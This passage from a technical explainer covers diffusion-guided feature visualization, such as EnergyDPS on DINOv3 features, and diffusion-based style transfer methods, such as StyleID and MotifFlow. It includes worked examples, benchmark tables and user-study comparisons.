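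Classifier guidance is the special case in which *s*(*x*) is the logarithm of *P*(*y* | *x*), the classifier's probability for class *y*. At *β* = 1, *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)*P*(*y* | *x*), which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of natural images of that class. A larger *β* gives more weight to images with a high *P*(*y* | *x*).

Suppose there are three types of natural image, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 1 and 3. There is also a noise image with an activation of 10 and a natural probability of 0. At *β* = 1, the weights of the natural types are 0.90, 0.09*e* = 0.245 and 0.01*e*³ = 0.201. Dividing each by their total of 1.345 gives the shares in the table:

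| Image | Activation | Natural share | Share at *β* = 1 | Share at *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Less common | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rare | 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Noise | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average activation | | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.28 |

Plain maximisation selects the noise image because its activation, 10, is the highest. Guided sampling never selects it, because the generator gives it a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any weight.

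The formula also differs from searching a dataset with a cut-off. Keeping only images with an activation above 0 leaves the last two natural types, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an average activation of 1.2. Guided sampling reaches the same average at *β* = 1.39, where the three types have shares of 0.47, 0.19 and 0.34. Its KL divergence from natural images is 1.02, compared with 2.30 for the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, the cut-off never stays closer to natural images than guided sampling does at the same average activation. But closeness is not always an advantage for interpretation, since almost half of the guided samples in this example do not activate the unit at all.

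### Where the approximation can fail

A real diffusion model may give a noise image a very small probability instead of zero. If the noise image in the example had a probability of one in a billion, its share would be about 8 percent at *β* = 2 and 99 percent at *β* = 3. Strong guidance can therefore bring back the adversarial images that the generator is meant to exclude.

The gradient is also only approximate. At a high noise level, many clean images are possible, and exact sampling requires the average of exp(*βs*) over all of them. Most methods evaluate *s* once, on the blurry estimate *x̂*₀. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become an image with activation 0 or 3, and the blurry estimate has activation 1. At *β* = 1, the exact calculation uses log[(1 + *e*³)/2], or about 2.36, while the shortcut uses 1. Their gradients can differ too. Zhou and colleagues prove that sampling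 with the exact correction would produce *q*, but the correction is normally impossible to compute. They considered training another network to estimate it, but they would have to retrain that network for every feature and every value of *β*.

### EnergyDPS on DINOv3 features

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, uses this shortcut with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Their tests took DINOv3 features from layer 20 of a convolutional version of that model. A feature can be active at many positions, so its score is 0.3 times its highest activation plus 0.7 times its average. EnergyDPS switches guidance off while the score is above a preset cap. This prevents extreme images, but it also means the samples do not follow *q* exactly.

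For 100 random features, Zhou and colleagues adjusted each method to reach activations similar to those of the top four ImageNet photographs. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and higher scores are better for both. People rated how clearly four images conveyed a shared concept.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating, 1 to 4 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
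| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 96 |

The ratings are averages over all four people in the detailed results. The averages mentioned earlier, 2.92 and 1.92, match those of only three people's scores. The raters disagreed about the size of the difference. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a version of Gemini, also rated EnergyDPS highest.

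The ratings are more informative than the quality measures, which don't take the feature into account. A diffusion model can produce attractive pictures unrelated to the feature. Even on quality, EnergyDPS's advantage was uneven. It scored almost the same as DiffExplainer on NRQM, and for features from layer 25, it and MACO both scored 0.43 on QualiCLIP.

### Which details come from the generator

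A realistic image makes a unit easier to interpret only if the relevant details come from the unit. Comparing two images under *q* shows how the generator can add others:

log[*q*(*x*₁)/*q*(*x*₂)] = log[*p*(*x*₁)/*p*(*x*₂)] + *β*[*s*(*x*₁) − *s*(*x*₂)].

If two images activate the unit equally, the last term is zero and the generator alone determines which appears more often. Suppose a unit responds only to fur, and among natural images that activate it equally, fur with a dog's face is nine times as common as fur without one. Nine out of ten samples of these images will then show a face, whatever the value of *β*, and a researcher could easily conclude that the unit detects dogs.

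Zhou and colleagues showed that an image can change greatly while a feature's activation stays about the same. They guided the sampler towards a feature and, with increasing strength, towards a text prompt describing a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 in four samples.

Four tests can help to separate the generator's contribution from the unit's:

1. **Vary the guidance and keep the noise.** Make several images from the same random numbers, starting with *β* = 0. Details already present without guidance come from the generator. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, samples with low activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, while samples with high activations showed a tennis ball. This test cannot clear the dog's face, because the generator may add a face as soon as guidance produces fur.

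2. **Edit the detail.** As when checking an ordinary visualization, replace the face with more fur and measure the activation again. This is the most direct test, although a clumsy edit can affect the activation for other reasons.

3. **Change the generator.** Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while NRQM barely changed. These measures do not reveal whether the two generators suggest the same concept, so people should describe both sets of images without knowing which is which. Agreement is only moderate evidence, because generators trained on similar photographs may share the same habits.

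4. **Change the unit.** Keep the generator and the random numbers, but guide towards other units. Details that appear for many unrelated units probably come from the generator. Zhou and colleagues made a related comparison between 100 neurons and 100 extracted features. GPT-5.4 gave the neurons' images an average of 2.24 for clarity and the features' images 2.90. The generator was the same for both, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

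A generator can also hide a unit's response to fine noise or to patterns that photographs never contain, because guided sampling tends to replace them with something natural. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A researcher looking for a network's weaknesses should therefore also optimise images without a generator.

### Matching style statistics during sampling

The same formula gives style guidance if *s*(*x*) is the negative of the style loss, which makes images closer to the painting's statistics more probable. *DiffRGD* (2026) computes Gram matrices from CLIP features and uses the difference between those of the estimated clean image and the style image. In tests with Stable Diffusion that combined five artworks with 20 prompts about animals, the paper reports a closer style match than other guidance methods and a similar match to the prompts. The prompt supplies the content,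 so no photograph is needed.

*One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) also matches Gram matrices of CLIP features, using Stable Diffusion 3.5. It reports clearer images than its baseline and attributes the improvement to more accurate guidance gradients. That explanation is plausible given the weakness of the single blurry estimate, but the only evidence for style on this model is example pictures.

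Strong style guidance can destroy an image's subject. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) applied Gram guidance to several diffusion models and checked whether a classifier still recognised the intended object. Under strong guidance, models that predict the noise, or a mixture of noise and image, matched the style statistics closely but produced images with no recognisable content, so the paper calls the match meaningless. A model that predicts the clean image directly kept 49.5 percent classifier accuracy at the same style distance as the best result from DiT, one of the noise-predicting models.

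Matching statistics and diffusion sampling can be closely related mathematically. If *f*(*x*) lists an image's statistics and *J* contains their gradients, ordinary texture synthesis takes the step

*x* ← *x* − *ηJ*ᵀ[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)].

The weight on each statistic's gradient is that statistic's current error, so the weight shrinks as the match improves. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) derives a diffusion sampler that combines the same gradients with weights fixed in advance for each noise level. The two procedures differ mainly in these weights and the added noise.

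### Transferring style through attention

Many recent methods transfer style without a style loss. They use the generator's attention layers, in which each position has a query, a key and a value. The query is compared with the keys at all positions, and the output is an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match:

output at *i* = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ/√*d*) *v*ⱼ,

where *d* is the length of the vectors. StyleID, a 2024 method, keeps the photograph's queries but takes the keys and values from the painting. If a patch of sky has a matching score of 2 for a swirl in the painting and 0 for a plain area, the output is 88 percent the swirl's value and 12 percent the plain area's. To obtain these vectors, the program first runs diffusion sampling backwards on both pictures.

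Unlike a Gram matrix, attention depends on position. In *StyleID++*, Xie and Kitahara (2026) showed the resulting fault by swapping regions of the style image. The textures were the same, so the output should have barely changed, but colours moved with the swapped regions. In FLUX, a transformer-based relative of diffusion models, the outputs before and after the swap differed by 0.63 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. Removing the position signals from the borrowed attention reduced the difference to 0.002.

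Removing those signals can let neighbouring patches of the photograph use unrelated parts of the painting. *StyleID++* therefore encourages related patches to use compatible parts. In a study with 20 people and 30 pairs of pictures, it received an overall rating of 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for StyleID.

Some methods combine attention with feature statistics. *Leveraging Diffusion Models for Stylization using Multiple Style Images* (Ruta, Djelouah and colleagues, 2025) applies AdaIN to the queries and keys and draws the style's values from several pictures by the same artist or in the same style. Averaging over these pictures helps keep their subjects out of the result. Separate networks supply the photograph's outlines and depth to preserve its structure.

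*MotifFlow* (Xie and Kitahara, 2026) adds gradient guidance to the borrowed attention in FLUX. At each step, the program computes one attention output from the painting's keys and values and another from the new image's own. It then changes the image to bring the two outputs closer, while a penalty keeps the image's queries near the photograph's. A smaller term matches Gram matrices of fine detail. Removing the attention guidance almost doubled the distance from the painting's texture, from 0.066 to 0.129, whereas removing the Gram term raised it only to 0.069. Gram matching therefore still helps, but most of the texture match now comes from the attention guidance.

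### Comparison with optimising each image

Newer generators have not clearly surpassed per-image optimisation in quality. The original method ranked first in Deng and colleagues' study, ahead of recent systems such as ChatGPT and USO. Deng and colleagues left StyleID out of their final selection, and neither *StyleID++* nor *MotifFlow* includes the original method in its comparisons, so it is unknown how the quality of these newer methods compares with that of the original.

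Two other studies did include some form of per-image optimisation. Ruta and colleagues asked 23 people which of two images better matched a set of style pictures. Their method won 56 percent of comparisons with NNST, an iterative method without a diffusion model, and 71 percent of those with StyleID. NNST was the closest rival even though it used only one style picture and participants judged its results against the whole set.

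In the *MotifFlow* study, 50 people made 250 judgements for each rival method. They preferred MotifFlow overall to USO in 74 percent of cases, to StyleID in 64 percent, and to Attention Distillation, which optimises each image to match attention outputs, in only 52 percent.

Such studies matter because the usual automatic measures correlate poorly with people's judgments. ArtFID, which combines LPIPS with a measure of distance from the style images, had correlations of 0.11 to 0.19 with Deng and colleagues' overall rankings. CSD, the main style measure in *MotifFlow*, had correlations of 0.07 to 0.17 with their style rankings. The old Gram loss had a higher average correlation, 0.47, when Deng and colleagues compared only images made from the same painting.

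Speed depends more on the method than on whether it uses a diffusion model:

| Method | How it transfers style | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original optimisation, 500 steps | Matches Gram matrices | 47 seconds in 2017 |
| AdaIN | Matches means and standard deviations in one pass | 0.1 seconds in 2017 |
| StyleID | Borrows the painting's keys and values | 6.0 seconds |
| Ruta and colleagues | Borrows keys and values and applies AdaIN | About 16 seconds |
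| MotifFlow | Borrows keys and values and adds guidance | 16.5 seconds |
| Attention Distillation | Optimises the image to match attention outputs | 17.8 seconds with Stable Diffusion, 136 with FLUX |

The hardware differs, so the 2017 figures would be lower today. Ruta and colleagues' method also needs a few minutes of training and up to half an hour to process a dozen style pictures. Some diffusion methods are much slower. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) measured 68 seconds for one and 227 seconds for another, compared with 9.7 seconds for its own method.

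The clearest improvement is in control over how much a picture changes. MotifFlow has one strength setting, and a given value changes different pictures by a similar amount. Across 50 pairs, the middle 80 percent of results at any setting lay within 0.19 of one another on LPIPS. At Attention Distillation's default content weight, the middle 80 percent ranged from 0.32 to 0.71, so some photographs barely changed while others lost most of their content. However, when Xie and Kitahara tuned that weight separately for each picture, Attention Distillation matched MotifFlow's style score on all 50 pairs while changing the photograph by a similar amount.
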